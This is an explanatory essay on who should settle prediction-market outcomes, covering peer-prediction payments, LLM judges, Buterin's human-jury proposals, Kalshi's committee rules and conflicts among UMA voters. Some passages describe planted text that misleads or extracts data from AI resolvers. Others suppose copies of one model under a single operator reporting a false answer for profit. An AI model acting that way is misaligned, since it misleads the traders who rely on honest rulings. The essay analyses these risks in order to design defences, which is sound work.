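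Setting *c* at the midpoint can greatly reduce the *k* needed to keep arbiters honest. An older version of the scheme used the market's closing price in place of *c*. Freeman and colleagues give the example of a poll question that closes at 89 cents, where a tenth of the arbiters read only news sources that always report "no". An arbiter who sees "yes" raises their estimate of the chance that a peer will also say yes from 89% to only 90%. Under the older rule, lying costs that arbiter 1% of *k*, so offsetting a $100 gain would take a *k* of $10,000. The midpoint rule reduces the required *k* to $250, but the market has to estimate μ₁ and μ₀ to use it.

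The condition above ties the reward for honesty to the largest position a resolver might hold, but UMA's 0.1% penalty doesn't grow with the number of contracts a voter holds.

### What the fees have to cover

Anonymous trading hides *n*, so Freeman and colleagues assume a cap on how much any arbiter spends on bets. They then use the trading fee, which sets a minimum price, to calculate how many contracts that money could buy. With a 5% fee, someone who sells a "yes" contract for 4.8 cents pays all 4.8 cents in fees, so nobody sells for less. An arbiter with $1,000 can buy at most 21,000 contracts at that price.

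With δ at 0.8, the limit on total payments would be 2 × 21,000 / 0.8, or $52,500. A 5% fee raises that much from about $1 million in bets, so in the worst case a market needs about that much betting to keep arbiters honest when each may have bet $1,000.

Freeman and colleagues put the necessary fee at about 4% when δ is 1 and no arbiter accounts for more than 0.1% of the money in the market. Solving their inequality exactly gives 4.6%, or about 8.5% for a less clear-cut question with δ at 0.3. These figures assume that an arbiter buys every contract at the lowest possible price.

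The estimates improve if each trader enters the market only once, because a large purchase then pushes up its own price. In a market with $1 million at risk and a δ of 1, a fee below 5% is enough even if one arbiter accounts for 2% of the money. If δ is 0.3, a fee of about 5% is enough for an arbiter with 0.5% of the money. That is the top of the 2–5% range the paper treats as typical. Delphi's charges add up to 2% of trading volume.

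The spending cap is the weakest part of the scheme, since an arbiter can trade through several accounts. Freeman and colleagues reply that a platform can assign arbiters to markets after trading closes. An arbiter who doesn't know which market they will resolve can't buy up its contracts beforehand, so the remaining danger is that they happen to have an ordinary bet in it. UMA lacks this protection because anyone with tokens can buy contracts first and vote later. A committed judge lacks it too, because Hall wants traders to be able to predict the resolver, while this scheme is safer if they can't.

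### When the arbiters are copies of one model

Scout's case for interested resolvers is weaker for AI than for people. A voter may need a bet to justify an evening of reading about Lebanon, but a model will do as much research as its operator pays for, with or without a bet. The matching payments also go to the operator, who chooses the model and its prompt, so they can discourage the operator from cheating but can't make the model read more carefully.

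The proof has a larger problem when the arbiters are copies of one model. It shows that honesty is an arbiter's best response if all the other arbiters are honest. That assumption is reasonable for ten strangers who can't confer, but ten copies may all give wrong answers at once, either because they share a mistake or because one operator controls them.

In the poll example, suppose one operator runs all ten arbiters and holds 1,000 "yes" contracts, and all ten copies find that the answer is no. If they all report no, every pair matches, the operator collects ten payments of $125, and the contracts pay nothing. If they all report yes, every pair still matches and the operator collects the same $1,250, plus $1,000 on the contracts. Raising *k* wouldn't help, because it would raise the operator's total equally in both cases.

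Freeman and colleagues acknowledge that arbiters could settle on uninformative answers that pay better than honest ones. They suggest borrowing from schemes that score arbiters over several questions. Such a scheme can detect arbiters who say yes to everything, because their answers match as often on unrelated questions as on the same one. It is less able to detect copies that answer honestly except where their operator has a bet.

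Arbiters can make the same mistake without any bad intent. If ten copies of a model all decide that an interim agreement counts as a "permanent" peace, they all match and all get paid, even if ten different operators run them and none has a bet. In the formula, δ measures agreement among arbiters, so copies that always agree have a δ of 1, and the required *k* in the example falls from $250 to $200. The formula therefore sets the lowest payments for the arbiters that are worst at catching each other's errors.

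A platform could respond by using models from several developers and pairing each one only with a model from a different developer. An operator would then need to control several of the chosen models to profit from a lie, and a model that misread a question in its own peculiar way would match its partners less often. The protection depends on how often different models make the same mistakes. The platform would also need to know which model each arbiter is really running. The original scheme relies on a similar check, since it assumes the platform can verify that its arbiters are distinct.

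### Letting later forecasters settle the question

*Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) goes further by removing the separate resolver. Forecasters report probabilities in turn, and the market has a fixed chance of ending after each report. It then pays almost everyone according to how close their report was to the final one. The design is mainly for questions whose answers are hard or impossible to verify, though it also works for verifiable ones.

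The score is the negative cross-entropy between the two forecasts. For a yes-or-no question, if the final forecast is *q* and an earlier one was *p*, the earlier forecaster's score is

*q* ln *p* + (1 − *q*) ln(1 − *p*)

If the final forecast is 80%, an earlier forecast of 80% scores −0.50, one of 60% scores −0.59, and one of 95% scores −0.64. Earlier forecasters do best by predicting what the last forecaster will think.

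This encourages honesty because the last forecaster has seen all the earlier reports and has some evidence of their own. That makes their forecast a reasonable stand-in for the truth, and an earlier forecaster's best guess at that last forecast is their own honest estimate. The random ending also means forecasters can't count on being the one who settles the market. Under the model's assumptions, honest reporting is an equilibrium, meaning that no one gains by deviating if everyone else is honest.

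Every forecaster in this market is a potential resolver, so the dual role is part of the design. The market's safeguard is that later forecasters know more than earlier ones. Copies of one model with the same sources may add nothing new. If the first copy misreads a scientific paper and forecasts 90%, the tenth may misread it the same way and confirm the forecast, and the market will reward them all for agreeing. Copies that search different sources could still add information, but any mistake from their shared training would remain.

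### Letting traders object but not decide

In *Evidence Markets*, Hossain, Andrade and colleagues (2026) consider and reject peer prediction for a market in which traders submit evidence as well as bets. Two of the four authors work at Gensyn. In their running example, traders bet on which of several language models is best at some task. Traders also submit test questions with answers, and a model's score is the share it answers correctly. Once the market has collected a set number of questions, it picks the winning model by a lottery that favours higher scores.

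The lottery limits what traders gain by holding back evidence that hurts their bets. Its temperature setting controls how strongly it favours the higher-scoring model. Take two models that score 70% and 30% on 100 questions. At a temperature of 0.5, a trader who has five of the questions can change either model's chance of winning by at most 5 percentage points by withholding some of them. But the weaker model wins about 31% of the time. Lowering the temperature to 0.1 cuts that to about 2% but raises the limit on the trader's influence to 25 points. Hossain and colleagues note that the market's creator can still use the scores directly, but the lottery determines which traders get paid.

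Someone also has to reject test questions that are wrong, irrelevant or duplicates. Other traders could do this under a peer prediction scheme, but they would have reasons to cheat. Those who already had bets would approve only evidence that helped them. Those who planned to bet later would want to reject all evidence, because each accepted item reduces the market's liquidity, so they could trade less before the price moved against them. Hossain and colleagues accept that payments like those of Freeman and colleagues could in principle outweigh these motives, but expect this to cost too much in payments and trading fees.

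A language model makes the decision instead, and traders can risk money to challenge it. The model accepts or rejects each item and gives its reasons. During a limited window, traders who disagree bid for the right to dispute the decision, and the winner puts up a stake and writes a counter-argument. The same model then reviews the whole exchange. If it reverses its decision, the challenger gets the stake back with a small reward. Otherwise the platform keeps the stake.

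This preserves part of Scout's argument, since traders who know something the judge has missed still have a reason to speak up, though their votes no longer decide the outcome. Hossain and colleagues expect traders without such knowledge to stay quiet because they have nothing to gain, but those traders could still profit from their bets, which is the problem that led Hossain and colleagues to reject peer prediction. If overturning a correct decision would win a trader $1,000, and a clever argument has a 10% chance of persuading the judge, the trader can expect to profit from trying at any stake below about $111, even without counting the reward. Larger stakes would discourage such attempts, but also honest challengers with little money, and the design calls for an upper limit on stakes to stop rich traders from dominating disputes.

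## The case for keeping traders out of resolution and giving people the final say

In the design by Hossain and colleagues, a trader who disputes a ruling appeals to the same model that made it. Some critics of AI resolvers would send the appeal to people instead, and would also bar anyone with a position from deciding. These proposals are often made together but address different problems. Barring traders keeps resolvers from having money at stake in their own rulings, following the old legal rule that nobody should judge their own case. Giving people the final say is meant to guard against a model's mistakes and attempts to mislead it, which would remain even if no AI ever placed a bet.

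A market can keep traders out of resolution without giving people the final say, or do the reverse. A committed AI judge with no appeal holds no position in the market, but nobody can overrule it. When UMA voters such as Scout resolve a question, people decide, but they may have bet on the answer.

### Buterin's open market and human jury

Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, has argued in essays and posts since 2024 that humans should have the final say. He is an investor in the prediction market Polymarket, according to The Block's *Polymarket investor Vitalik Buterin says prediction markets need to stop catering to 'dumb opinions'*.

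Vitalik Buterin calls his general approach info finance. As quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Info Finance* (2024), he says a designer should "start from a fact that you want to know" and then build a market that draws it out of traders. That fact can be what a trusted group of people would decide. Buterin's *From prediction markets to info finance* (2024) describes a scheme of this kind, which he credits to the economist Robin Hanson.

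Suppose a panel of people can settle any question well but is slow and expensive. For each question, the platform opens a market on what the panel would say if asked, and the price serves as a quick estimate of the panel's verdict. The platform consults the panel in perhaps one case in 10,000, which it picks at random or because the betting is heavy, and pays the traders according to the panel's verdict. In all other cases, it can cancel the trades, pay everyone nothing, or treat the answer closer to the price as true.

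Traders have very little to earn when checks are rare. If a contract costs 60 cents and a trader thinks there is a 70% chance the panel would say yes, the trader expects to make 10 cents when the panel sits. If the panel sits once in 10,000 cases and the platform cancels the other trades, the average gain per contract is a thousandth of a cent. A trader who bought 100 contracts in each of 10,000 such markets could expect to make $10 in total.

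Buterin expects AI models to research questions that pay too little for any person to do the work. In the passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Vitalik on AI and crypto* (2024), he argues that AIs will work for less than $1 an hour and that thousands of them would answer a question with a $50 subsidy. The reward for any one answer may be tiny, but a model that predicts well in general could earn millions.

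The scheme suits small decisions, such as whether a social media post breaks a site's rules, better than bets on a ceasefire, because people who make those bets want a payout every time. A platform could keep their market and open a second one on what a jury would say about the ceasefire. The price in the second market would then settle the first unless somebody called the jury. But a trader with a large position in the first market would have a reason to push the price in the second.

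Suppose a trader could earn $10,000 from a false answer, and a jury would expose the answer whenever it checked. If the jury checked one case in 10,000, the trader would have to lose almost $100 million each time it was caught to make cheating unprofitable on average. If the jury checked one case in ten, a loss of $90,000 would be enough. Randomly checking one case in 10,000 can't protect a large market, so the platform has to aim its checks at the cases where cheating pays.

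In September 2025 Buterin proposed letting anyone trigger a check on AI models that hand out funding (Richardson, 2025, *Vitalik Buterin Warns Against ‘Naive AI Governance,’ Pushes for This Market-Driven Alternative*). A security researcher had just shown that text planted by a stranger could lead a chatbot to reveal its user's private data, and Buterin concluded that people would plant text wherever they could to sway a model that hands out funding. He was discussing grants, but a model that settles bets also decides who gets money, and it reads news stories and web pages that outsiders can write.

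He proposes instead an open market where anyone can contribute a model or call for a spot check, with a human jury to judge the results. He considers this "inherently more robust" than building in a single model. Text that misleads one model may fail on another, and both the people who submit models and outside speculators have a reason to look for problems and correct them quickly.

The jury gives such a market a trusted source of truth to resolve against. "You always have to bootstrap from some ground truth signal that you trust," Buterin wrote in a reply quoted in AMBCrypto's *Why ‘info finance’ is the future, not ‘AI governance,’ per Vitalik Buterin*. He thought this should realistically be a human jury whose members use language models to help them. He also warned that people could fool a model more subtly, by making a bad case look respectable.

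This is close to the opposite of Hall's advice to name the judge before trading starts, which can give anyone who wants to mislead the judge months to study it. Buterin warned in January 2024 that a huge amount of money could vanish at once if a market relied on an AI oracle that turned out to be attackable. According to Cryptonary, his concern was that attackers can study a public model, while encrypting one takes a great deal of computing. A jury is harder to prepare for, since the platform can choose its members after trading closes. But a planted news story might fool jurors as easily as it fools a model.

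Buterin agrees that people should have the final say, but he would exclude judges with a financial stake only from the last appeal. Models with money at stake could still propose answers. In his 2024 version, AIs take part in the early rounds of a dispute, and people step in only after several escalations, when both sides have committed large sums. He compares the market to an engine and the trusted mechanism above it to a steering wheel. In a later post, carried by MEXC, he says this upper layer should be "capture-resistant" and "non-financialized".

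A dispute on the prediction platform Trueo led Buterin to recommend a further safeguard in May 2026: private voting by the people who attest to outcomes. One of Trueo's council members had acknowledged that many people were unhappy with a verdict and that the platform needed more precise rules, according to MEXC. Digital Today explains that outsiders who know where the attesters stand before a verdict is final may try to influence it. UMA hides votes for only the first day of voting. A permanently secret ballot would also prevent a briber from checking whether the bribed person voted as agreed, but it would not fix a badly worded question.

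### How Kalshi keeps its judges apart from its traders

Kalshi already gives people the final say, and its rules keep most of those people from trading. Each contract names the sources used to settle it. For a football game, Kalshi's *FOOTBALLGAMEWIN* lists the league first, then ESPN, CBS Sports and several other news organisations in a fixed order. Revisions published after the contract expires don't count. According to Kalshi's *Market Outcomes*, staff take from one hour to more than twelve hours to determine the outcome, depending mostly on when the data arrive.

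For harder cases there is an Outcome Review Committee, which Kalshi (2025) describes in its rulebook of January that year. It has three members, each appointed for a year by another committee that consists entirely of outside directors. At least two of the three must also be outside directors, whom the rulebook calls Public Directors. Nobody qualifies as one who, within the past year, has:

- worked for Kalshi or an affiliate;
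- traded on the exchange, or been an officer or director of a firm that did;
- received more than $100,000 a year from Kalshi for legal, accounting or consulting work, personally or through a firm.

The same conditions apply to a director's immediate family. Members must disclose any interest in a matter and take no part in discussing or voting on it. Kalshi's board normally prevails when it disagrees with a committee, but the rulebook makes an exception for this one.

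In a notice about its sources, Kalshi also bars three groups from trading a contract: employees of the organisation that supplies the result, people with important nonpublic information, and anyone able to influence the outcome. Read literally, the last group includes whoever decides how the contract resolves.

The separation has gaps. The committee's third member can be a Kalshi insider, and two members make a quorum if one is a Public Director. Kalshi also decides "at its sole discretion" whether to start a review, whereas Buterin would let anyone start one. In an emergency, the board or two managers can change a contract's terms or cancel it, with the chief executive's approval.

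Kalshi also lets an affiliated company trade on its exchange for profit. The affiliate gets its capital from the holding company that owns both businesses, and at least one Kalshi employee sits on its board. Kalshi requires the affiliate to use separate premises, servers and software, and bars it from accessing private information about trading or settlement. These rules keep the affiliate from learning about a ruling early, but the owner still profits if the ruling favours the affiliate's bets. The rules also wouldn't prevent shared mistakes if Kalshi's staff and the affiliate's traders relied on the same outside model.

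DeFi Rate's *How Kalshi and Polymarket Settle Event Contracts (and Disputes)* criticises Kalshi for offering no formal arbitration and no independent appeal. The first criticism appears to conflict with Kalshi's rulebook, which has a chapter on arbitration. DeFi Rate also points to a rule that lets Kalshi settle a market at its last traded price if it considers the outcome impossible to resolve. Traders then set the payout, even though none of them sits on the committee, and anyone who expects the rule to apply has a reason to push up the final price.

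### What the US regulator requires

The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates Kalshi, already has rules on conflicts of interest among decision-makers. According to Kalshi's rulebook, the Commodity Exchange Act requires exchanges to have adequate procedures to prevent conflicts of interest. CFTC Regulation 1.69 bars members of an exchange's board or its disciplinary and oversight committees from deliberating or voting on a matter in which they have an interest.

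If Kalshi's committee asked a language model for a ruling and adopted it, the regulation as Kalshi describes it would cover bets by the committee's members but not by the company that ran the model, because the model isn't a member. The broader duty to prevent conflicts might still apply, but it doesn't specify whether the exchange would have to look at the model's operator, its developer or every trader using a copy.

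The CFTC's main proposal of 2026, issued in June, is a rule on the types of event contract that exchanges may list, according to the Congressional Research Service's *CFTC Issues Proposed Rule Regarding Prediction Markets* (2026). The rule would set up a 90-day review and a list of public interest factors to apply to each contract, but it would not deal with AI resolvers. Markets Media reports that it addresses only one aspect of a wider notice that the CFTC published in March, and that more rules may follow. A later rule would be the natural place to cover AI resolvers.

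The CFTC can also overrule an exchange directly. In July 2026 Kalshi adopted an emergency rule to force the liquidation of certain trades that had already gone through. The CFTC's *Order Staying Emergency Rule Filed by KalshiEX LLC* (2026) suspended that rule and directed Kalshi to fulfil open trades involving Michigan residents. The order shows that Kalshi's decisions about its customers' contracts aren't always final, although the dispute wasn't about who had won a bet.

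### What a separation rule would have to bar

A rule that "the same AI" may not both trade on a forecast and resolve it could mean four things, which differ mostly in what the platform has to know.

| Who may not trade on the question | What the platform has to find out | What gets past the rule |
|---|---|---|
| The agent that resolves it | Which accounts the agent controls | A second copy of the agent |
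| Anyone using the resolver's model | Which model is behind each order | A sister model, or a person who asks the model for advice |
| Anyone using a model of the same family | Which model is behind each order, and how it was made | Other families that make the same mistakes |
| Whoever operates the resolver | Who owns each account | Hidden accounts, and strangers using the same model |

A platform that runs its own resolver can easily bar a single agent from both trading and resolving by giving the resolver no trading account and no memory of other sessions. Barring one agent achieves little on its own, because the operator can start another copy in a minute.

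A ban on a model or model family is much harder to enforce, since orders don't show which model they came from. The developer of a hosted model might be able to tell from its logs, but it would have to hand over customers' records. If someone runs an open model on their own computer, the developer has no logs. It's also unclear what counts as a model trading. Someone who asks a chatbot about a ceasefire and then places the bet by hand has used the model's forecast just as an automated agent would.

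A platform could reverse the rule and choose a resolver from a family that none of the traders had used, but it would soon run out of families. In the Arcada trial, a question on which all six models traded would have disqualified all five developers. If five families are good enough to resolve a question and each trader picks one at random, there is a 48% chance that at least one family is still unused after ten traders. With twenty traders the chance falls to 6%, and popular markets attract thousands. The platform could ignore small positions, but it would still rely on traders to declare truthfully which model they had used.

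A ban on the operator is the most practical of the four on an exchange that knows who its customers are. It resembles Kalshi's existing rules for its committee but would also exclude affiliates. On Delphi, it would stop the creator of a market from holding a position in it while running the judge. It should probably extend to a developer that can alter a hosted judge, since that developer can influence the outcome. On a market with anonymous wallets, it would face the enforcement problem that Freeman and colleagues raised.

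The rule against judging one's own case supports barring an agent and its operator from resolving a question the agent has bet on, because both have a stake in the outcome. It gives no reason to bar an unrelated trader who uses the resolver's model but whose winnings go to someone else. Banning a whole model or model family needs a separate argument, either that such a trader can foresee the resolver's mistakes or that the resolver will favour answers like its own. The strength of that argument depends on how large these effects are, and the ban would have enough drawbacks that a platform should want to see them measured first.

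### Objections to human judges

Human judges can have conflicts of interest too. Kalshi's affiliate is one example, and the dealers who rule on credit-default swaps while trading them are another. Unlike a model, a committee member can also take a bribe. But a platform can ask named people what they own, remove those with an interest and punish those who lie. Kalshi's rules do some of this, while UMA lets people vote on markets in which they hold positions. Avoiding conflicts of interest is therefore a reason to prefer a committee of outsiders to token holders with a stake in the outcome, but not to a committed judge. A model has no bets to disclose, although the people who run it may.

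People are also slow and expensive, but how much that matters depends on how many cases reach them. Suppose a jury of eleven costs $550. If 1.5% of questions went to it, roughly the share of proposals disputed on UMA, the average cost would be $8.25 per question. That is negligible for a $345 million contract on Iran but far too much for the $10 markets that Buterin has in mind. At Buterin's rate of one case in 10,000, the average falls to 5.5 cents. Kota's plan to send people only the questions on which AI resolvers disagree would also reduce the number of cases they handle.

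If appealing to a jury were cheap, every losing trader would want to do it. Buterin's 2024 version discourages idle appeals by requiring both sides to commit more and more money before people step in. But this could also shut out someone like Garrick Wilhelm, who had $567 at stake in the ceasefire market and might not have had thousands more to put up, however good his case was.

The hardest objection to answer is that jurors will ask the same models. Buterin expects them to use language models, and a juror with an unfamiliar question about Lebanese politics would be right to look for help. But a jury can correct a model's mistake only if its members are willing to disagree with the model.

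Suppose the model has given a wrong answer, and each of eleven jurors would get the question right 80% of the time on their own. If they decide separately, the majority will be right about 99% of the time. Now suppose each juror has a one in four chance of copying the model's answer. The jury then corrects the mistake about 75% of the time. If the chance is one in two, the jury corrects it only about 25% of the time and otherwise confirms it.

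A platform could ask jurors to record a verdict before they consult a model, or give them answers from several competing models with their sources. Buterin's open market would supply those competing answers. Both measures would help more against a mistake unique to one model than against one that most models share. A strict ban on the traders' model family would have to cover any chatbot that a juror opens at home, which no platform could check.

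## What happened where people who traded also decided the outcome

The case for barring traders from resolving forecasts rests on the assumption that people rule differently when they have bet on the outcome. People have ruled on their own bets for long enough to test this. UMA's voters do it on Polymarket, banks did it for decades when they set the interest rate known as LIBOR, and dealers still do it when they decide whether a borrower has defaulted.

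### Three investigations of UMA's voters

Three news organisations examined UMA's voters in May 2026. In the *Wall Street Journal*, Osipovich and Kessler looked for voters who also traded on Polymarket. Bloomberg's *Nine anonymous crypto whales gain control over Polymarket dispute outcomes worth billions*, by Nicole and Pogkas, analysed the power of the largest wallets. In *Barron's*, Devor's *Polymarket’s Most Contentious Debates Are Being Decided by Anonymous Crypto Votes* (2026) checked a random sample of disputes.

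| Investigation | Main finding |
|---|---|
| *Wall Street Journal* | At least 60% of active voters had direct links to Polymarket accounts. In more than 300 disputes over a year, about one in five, at least one voter had an open position. |
| Bloomberg | Nine wallets held about half of the voting power. |
| *Barron's* | Voters had live bets in 36 of 50 disputes sampled from a four-month period, and every one of them voted the way they had bet. |

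Later accounts often confuse Bloomberg's findings with the *Journal*'s. Gensyn credits the finding about the nine wallets to the *Journal*, but it is Bloomberg's. Briefs, a newsletter, reports in its summary of Bloomberg's work that the ten largest wallets accounted for more than half the vote in most disputes, but Chepkova attributes that figure to the *Journal*. Bloomberg counted 230 contracts sent to a UMA ruling in April, with about $1 billion in disputed volume.

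Nine wallets with half the staked tokens couldn't force a result on their own, because UMA requires 65%. But they could block any answer they disliked, since everyone else would also fall short of 65%, and they would need support from holders of only another 15% of the tokens to win.

Journalists can study whether UMA voters also trade on Polymarket because votes and trades both leave public records, which show wallet addresses but not names. An analyst can look for a voter's address among Polymarket's traders, or for payments between the voter's wallet and one that trades there. This method misses voters who move their money through an exchange, where customers' funds mix. It can also mistake different people for the same person, because two wallets that pay each other may belong to friends, or to a service that votes on behalf of many token holders.

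The *Barron's* rate of 72% is far above the *Journal*'s one in five, and chance doesn't explain the gap, because 36 out of a random sample of 50 suggests a true rate between about 58% and 83%. The investigations covered different periods and may have counted links differently. Devor also used an AI coding tool to query the blockchain, which could have introduced mistakes. Voters with bets are clearly common in disputes, but the true rate is uncertain.

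### Why a matching vote isn't proof of a false one

Every vote in the *Barron's* sample matched the voter's bet, a pattern that honest voters would produce as well as corrupt ones. Someone who reads a contract, concludes that the answer is no and buys "no" will later vote no for the same reason. The record would be the same if that person voted no only to protect the bet.

One might still expect a few honest voters to change their minds after betting. If that happened in one dispute out of ten and the voters kept their bets, the chance of finding no mismatch in 36 disputes would be 0.9³⁶, or about 2%. But trading on Polymarket continues during the vote, so a voter who changes their mind can sell before voting and never show up as a mismatch. Better evidence would be a voter who argued for one answer before buying and the opposite one afterwards, or a consistent difference between voters with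 and without bets on the same dispute.

UMA's founder, Hart Lambur, told *Barron's* that the conflicted votes "didn't shift the overall vote outcome at all". If so, those votes cost nobody any money directly, though they could still have been dishonest. He also treats each vote as separate from the others, but voters watch one another closely.

Polymarket ran a $12 million market on whether Donald Trump would talk to Xi Jinping in March 2026. Trump had told reporters that the two had spoken, but Chinese state media never confirmed it. On March 29 a voter with roughly 10% of the voting power announced a "yes" vote on Discord, and the market's odds climbed as high as 96.5% without any fresh news. Polymarket then declared that there was no consensus of credible reporting. Dozens of voters switched sides, and the market resolved "no".

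Two voters in that dispute held "no" contracts and voted no, but Polymarket's statement appears to have mattered far more than their votes. Anyone who knew the Discord announcement was coming could also have profited without winning the vote, by buying "yes" beforehand and selling near the peak. Devor doesn't report that the voter did this, and comparing votes with positions at the end of the dispute wouldn't reveal it.

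Polymarket replied to *Barron's* that its penalties strongly discourage voting against a verifiable outcome, whatever else a voter owns. But UMA tokens cost 51 cents at the time, so a voter with a million of them would have lost only $510 for being outvoted, less than the voter could gain from a favorable ruling on 1,000 contracts.

UMA argues more convincingly that a corrupt ruling would wreck the token's price. But the price had already fallen 98% from its 2021 peak, and all the tokens in circulation were worth about $46 million. Trading volume on the disputed Iran contract was more than seven times that. Volume overstates how much money a ruling can redirect, because the same contracts change hands many times. Even so, the token's value, which is supposed to keep voters honest, has shrunk as the bets have grown.

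### Four disputes

A post on Oxford Law Blogs (2026) argues that many disputes, perhaps most, have no obvious answer for voters to converge on. If they did, the parties would usually settle to avoid the cost of a hearing. This reasoning applies imperfectly to Polymarket, where thousands of anonymous traders can't negotiate a settlement and one of them can force a dispute by posting a bond. But the lack of an obvious answer does explain why bad wording and bad faith are so hard to tell apart in the best-known cases.

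The Ukraine minerals contract most suggests misuse of votes. About $7 million had been traded on whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with the Trump administration before April 2025. The market resolved "yes" in late March, although the two governments didn't sign a deal until April 30. Polymarket admitted that the result contradicted its clarification, but refused refunds because it didn't regard this as a market failure. Critics alleged that one holder had cast about 5 million tokens, a quarter of the vote, from three accounts.

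Even if the allegation is true, a quarter of the vote is well short of 65%, so many other voters must have voted "yes" too, either because they agreed or because they expected "yes" to win and wanted to avoid the penalty. Ukraine had also said it was willing to sign, which gave honest voters some reason, though not much, to vote "yes". Polymarket's terms forbade manipulation, but DL News found that they didn't define it, so it isn't clear that voting to protect a bet broke any rule.

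Three months later, traders disputed a contract on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, would wear a suit before July 2025, which attracted more than $237 million in bets. On June 25 he wore an outfit that the BBC and the *New York Post* called a suit, according to *‘This Isn’t Decentralized,’ Says Polymarket Power User as Zelenskyy’s Suit Controversy Unfolds*. The market was first marked "yes", but UMA's voters reversed that on July 1, and "no" became final a week later, according to Particle.news' *Polymarket Confirms ‘No’ Ruling on Zelenskyy Suit Wager and Faces Legal Threats*. The word "suit" is vague enough that people without a bet could have disagreed too. Still, the press coverage makes "no" harder to defend than "yes", and losing traders blamed the largest token holders.

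In the third case, everyone agreed about what had happened. Strategy, a company that holds a large reserve of bitcoin, sold 32 bitcoins between May 26 and May 31, 2026, but disclosed the sale in a regulatory filing only on June 1. An $85 million contract depended on whether it would sell any by May 31. Protos' *Strategy’s BTC sale sends Polymarket into disarray* reports that somebody proposed "no" before traders noticed the filing, and that a second "no" proposal followed the first dispute. Some token holders argued on Discord that an announcement after the deadline came too late to count. The vote ended in "no" on June 3.

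One critic quoted in The Defiant's *$85M Polymarket Dispute Over Strategy's May Bitcoin Sale*, who was promoting a rival platform's system, accused large holders of exploiting vague rules to save their own positions. An honest voter could have voted "no" by reading the deadline as applying to the announcement, but that reading is a stretch if the contract asked only about the sale.

The Iran dispute that Dina reported was mainly about wording. Voters had to decide whether "permanent" meant that the agreement itself had to be final, or only that the parties intended the fighting to end for good. A rule against voting on one's own bets would have removed a reason for suspicion in all four disputes, but in the Iran dispute, voters with no position would still have had to decide what the word meant.

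### The lawsuit and the changes so far

Two traders who had bet on "yes" in the Strategy market, William Wood and Thomas Bush, sued Polymarket on July 3, 2026, in the New York Supreme Court, a trial court. They say Polymarket retroactively added a requirement of public confirmation by May 31, and that Strategy's filing was enough proof under the original rules, according to The Block's *Two traders sue Polymarket over disputed resolution of Strategy bitcoin sale market* (2026). They want the $1 per contract that a "yes" would have paid. The Defiant's *Traders Sue Polymarket, CEO Coplan Over Strategy Market Decision* adds that they seek triple damages and an injunction, and that Polymarket had not publicly responded when the article was published.

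The main claims are breach of contract and deceptive business practices. Wood and Bush could win without showing that any UMA voter had a bet, so the case may settle who is responsible for a late clarification without addressing whether voters should be allowed to trade. Polymarket will probably cite its terms of use, which, as Osipovich and Kessler note, disclaim responsibility for disputes over how contracts resolve.

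Polymarket has been inconsistent about intervening. It once refunded traders because it believed UMA had ruled wrongly, but it refused refunds over the minerals deal. Its founder, Shayne Coplan, has called the dispute process "messy" and said improvements are coming, according to Chepkova.

The clearest change since June is in the new contracts that OpenZeppelin audited in July, which let Polymarket resolve a market directly. That gives traders a company to complain to, but it doesn't stop UMA token holders from voting on their own bets. Polymarket's separate US platform doesn't use UMA, but it handled $3.25 billion of trading in June, compared with $10.7 billion on the main platform. More than three quarters of the trading was therefore still on the platform that sends disputes to UMA's voters.

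### LIBOR, where traders asked their colleagues for a favour

The London Interbank Offered Rate, or LIBOR, was meant to measure what large banks paid to borrow from one another. Loans and derivatives worth hundreds of trillions of dollars were tied to it. Each morning, the banks on a panel stated the rate at which they believed they could borrow. A bank might not have borrowed anything that day, so there was often no transaction to check its stated rate against.

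The banks that submitted rates also traded derivatives whose value depended on the result. To limit any one bank's influence, the administrator of the dollar rate discarded the four highest and four lowest of 16 submissions and averaged the middle eight. If the banks submit 5.00%, 5.01% and so on up to 5.15%, the middle eight run from 5.04% to 5.11% and average 5.075%. If the bank at 5.11% submits 4.90% instead, the administrator discards that submission as too low, but the average still drops to 5.065% because the middle eight now run from 5.03% to 5.10%.

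That is a hundredth of a percentage point, which is worth $250,000 on a $10 billion derivative that pays three months' interest. A bigger lie would have gained the bank nothing more, because its answer was already among those trimmed. Trimming therefore limits what one dishonest resolver can do, much as the proportional payout of Freeman and colleagues does, but the other side can still lose a lot if the bets are large enough.

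Britain's Financial Services Authority fined Barclays £59.5 million in June 2012. Its notice lists at least 173 requests about dollar LIBOR between January 2005 and May 2009, in which traders asked the bank's submitters for a rate that would suit the traders' positions. The submitters generally had no such positions of their own. The authority also found that Barclays had lowered its submissions during the financial crisis because it feared bad press about its health. A resolver may likewise have reasons to shade an answer that are unrelated to any bet, and a register of positions would not have revealed Barclays' fear of bad press.

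The regulators could prove their case because the traders had put their requests in emails and chat messages. A match between submissions and positions would have been weaker evidence, for the same reason as with UMA's voters. Britain's Supreme Court considered a similar point in July 2025, when it quashed the conviction of Tom Hayes, a former UBS and Citigroup trader. The trial judge had in effect told the jury that a submission influenced by trading interests could not be honest. The Supreme Court held that the jury should have decided this itself, but said there was ample evidence on which a properly instructed jury could have convicted.

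LIBOR gives the clearest evidence that a financial interest can corrupt resolution, because traders' messages show them asking for a particular rate and saying why. Regulators eventually moved the market away from rates based on banks' estimates. The panel of banks for dollar LIBOR stopped submitting rates in June 2023, and the main replacement is calculated from actual overnight loans.

Traders can manipulate even a rate based on real trades. CryptoNexa's *Stanford study pins Polymarket bitcoin settlement manipulation on contract design* (2026) describes a working paper from Stanford and Singapore Management University that examined about 16,000 of Polymarket's five-minute bitcoin contracts. The paper found bursts of bitcoin trading on the exchange Binance in the last seconds before contracts settled, and estimated that these shifted about $1.28 million, an average of $80 per contract, from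 ordinary traders to more sophisticated ones over two months. The manipulation took place in the underlying market, and the price feed reported the resulting prices. Polymarket's short-term contracts now compare average prices, which makes a last-second push less effective.

### Dealers who rule on defaults

A credit default swap works like insurance on a loan. The buyer pays a regular premium, and the seller covers the loss if the borrower defaults. Whether a default has occurred can be a matter of interpretation when a company delays a payment or a government renegotiates its debts. Since 2009, regional Determinations Committees have made that decision. They were set up under the rules of the International Swaps and Derivatives Association (ISDA), the industry's trade body.

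A full committee has 15 voting firms, of which ten are dealers and five are investors. All of them may trade the swaps they rule on, and the rules don't disqualify a firm for holding a position. A ruling on whether a default has occurred needs 80% of the votes, or 12 out of 15, so the ten dealers can't settle a question on their own, and any four firms can block a ruling. If neither side reaches 80%, the question goes to a panel of outside experts.

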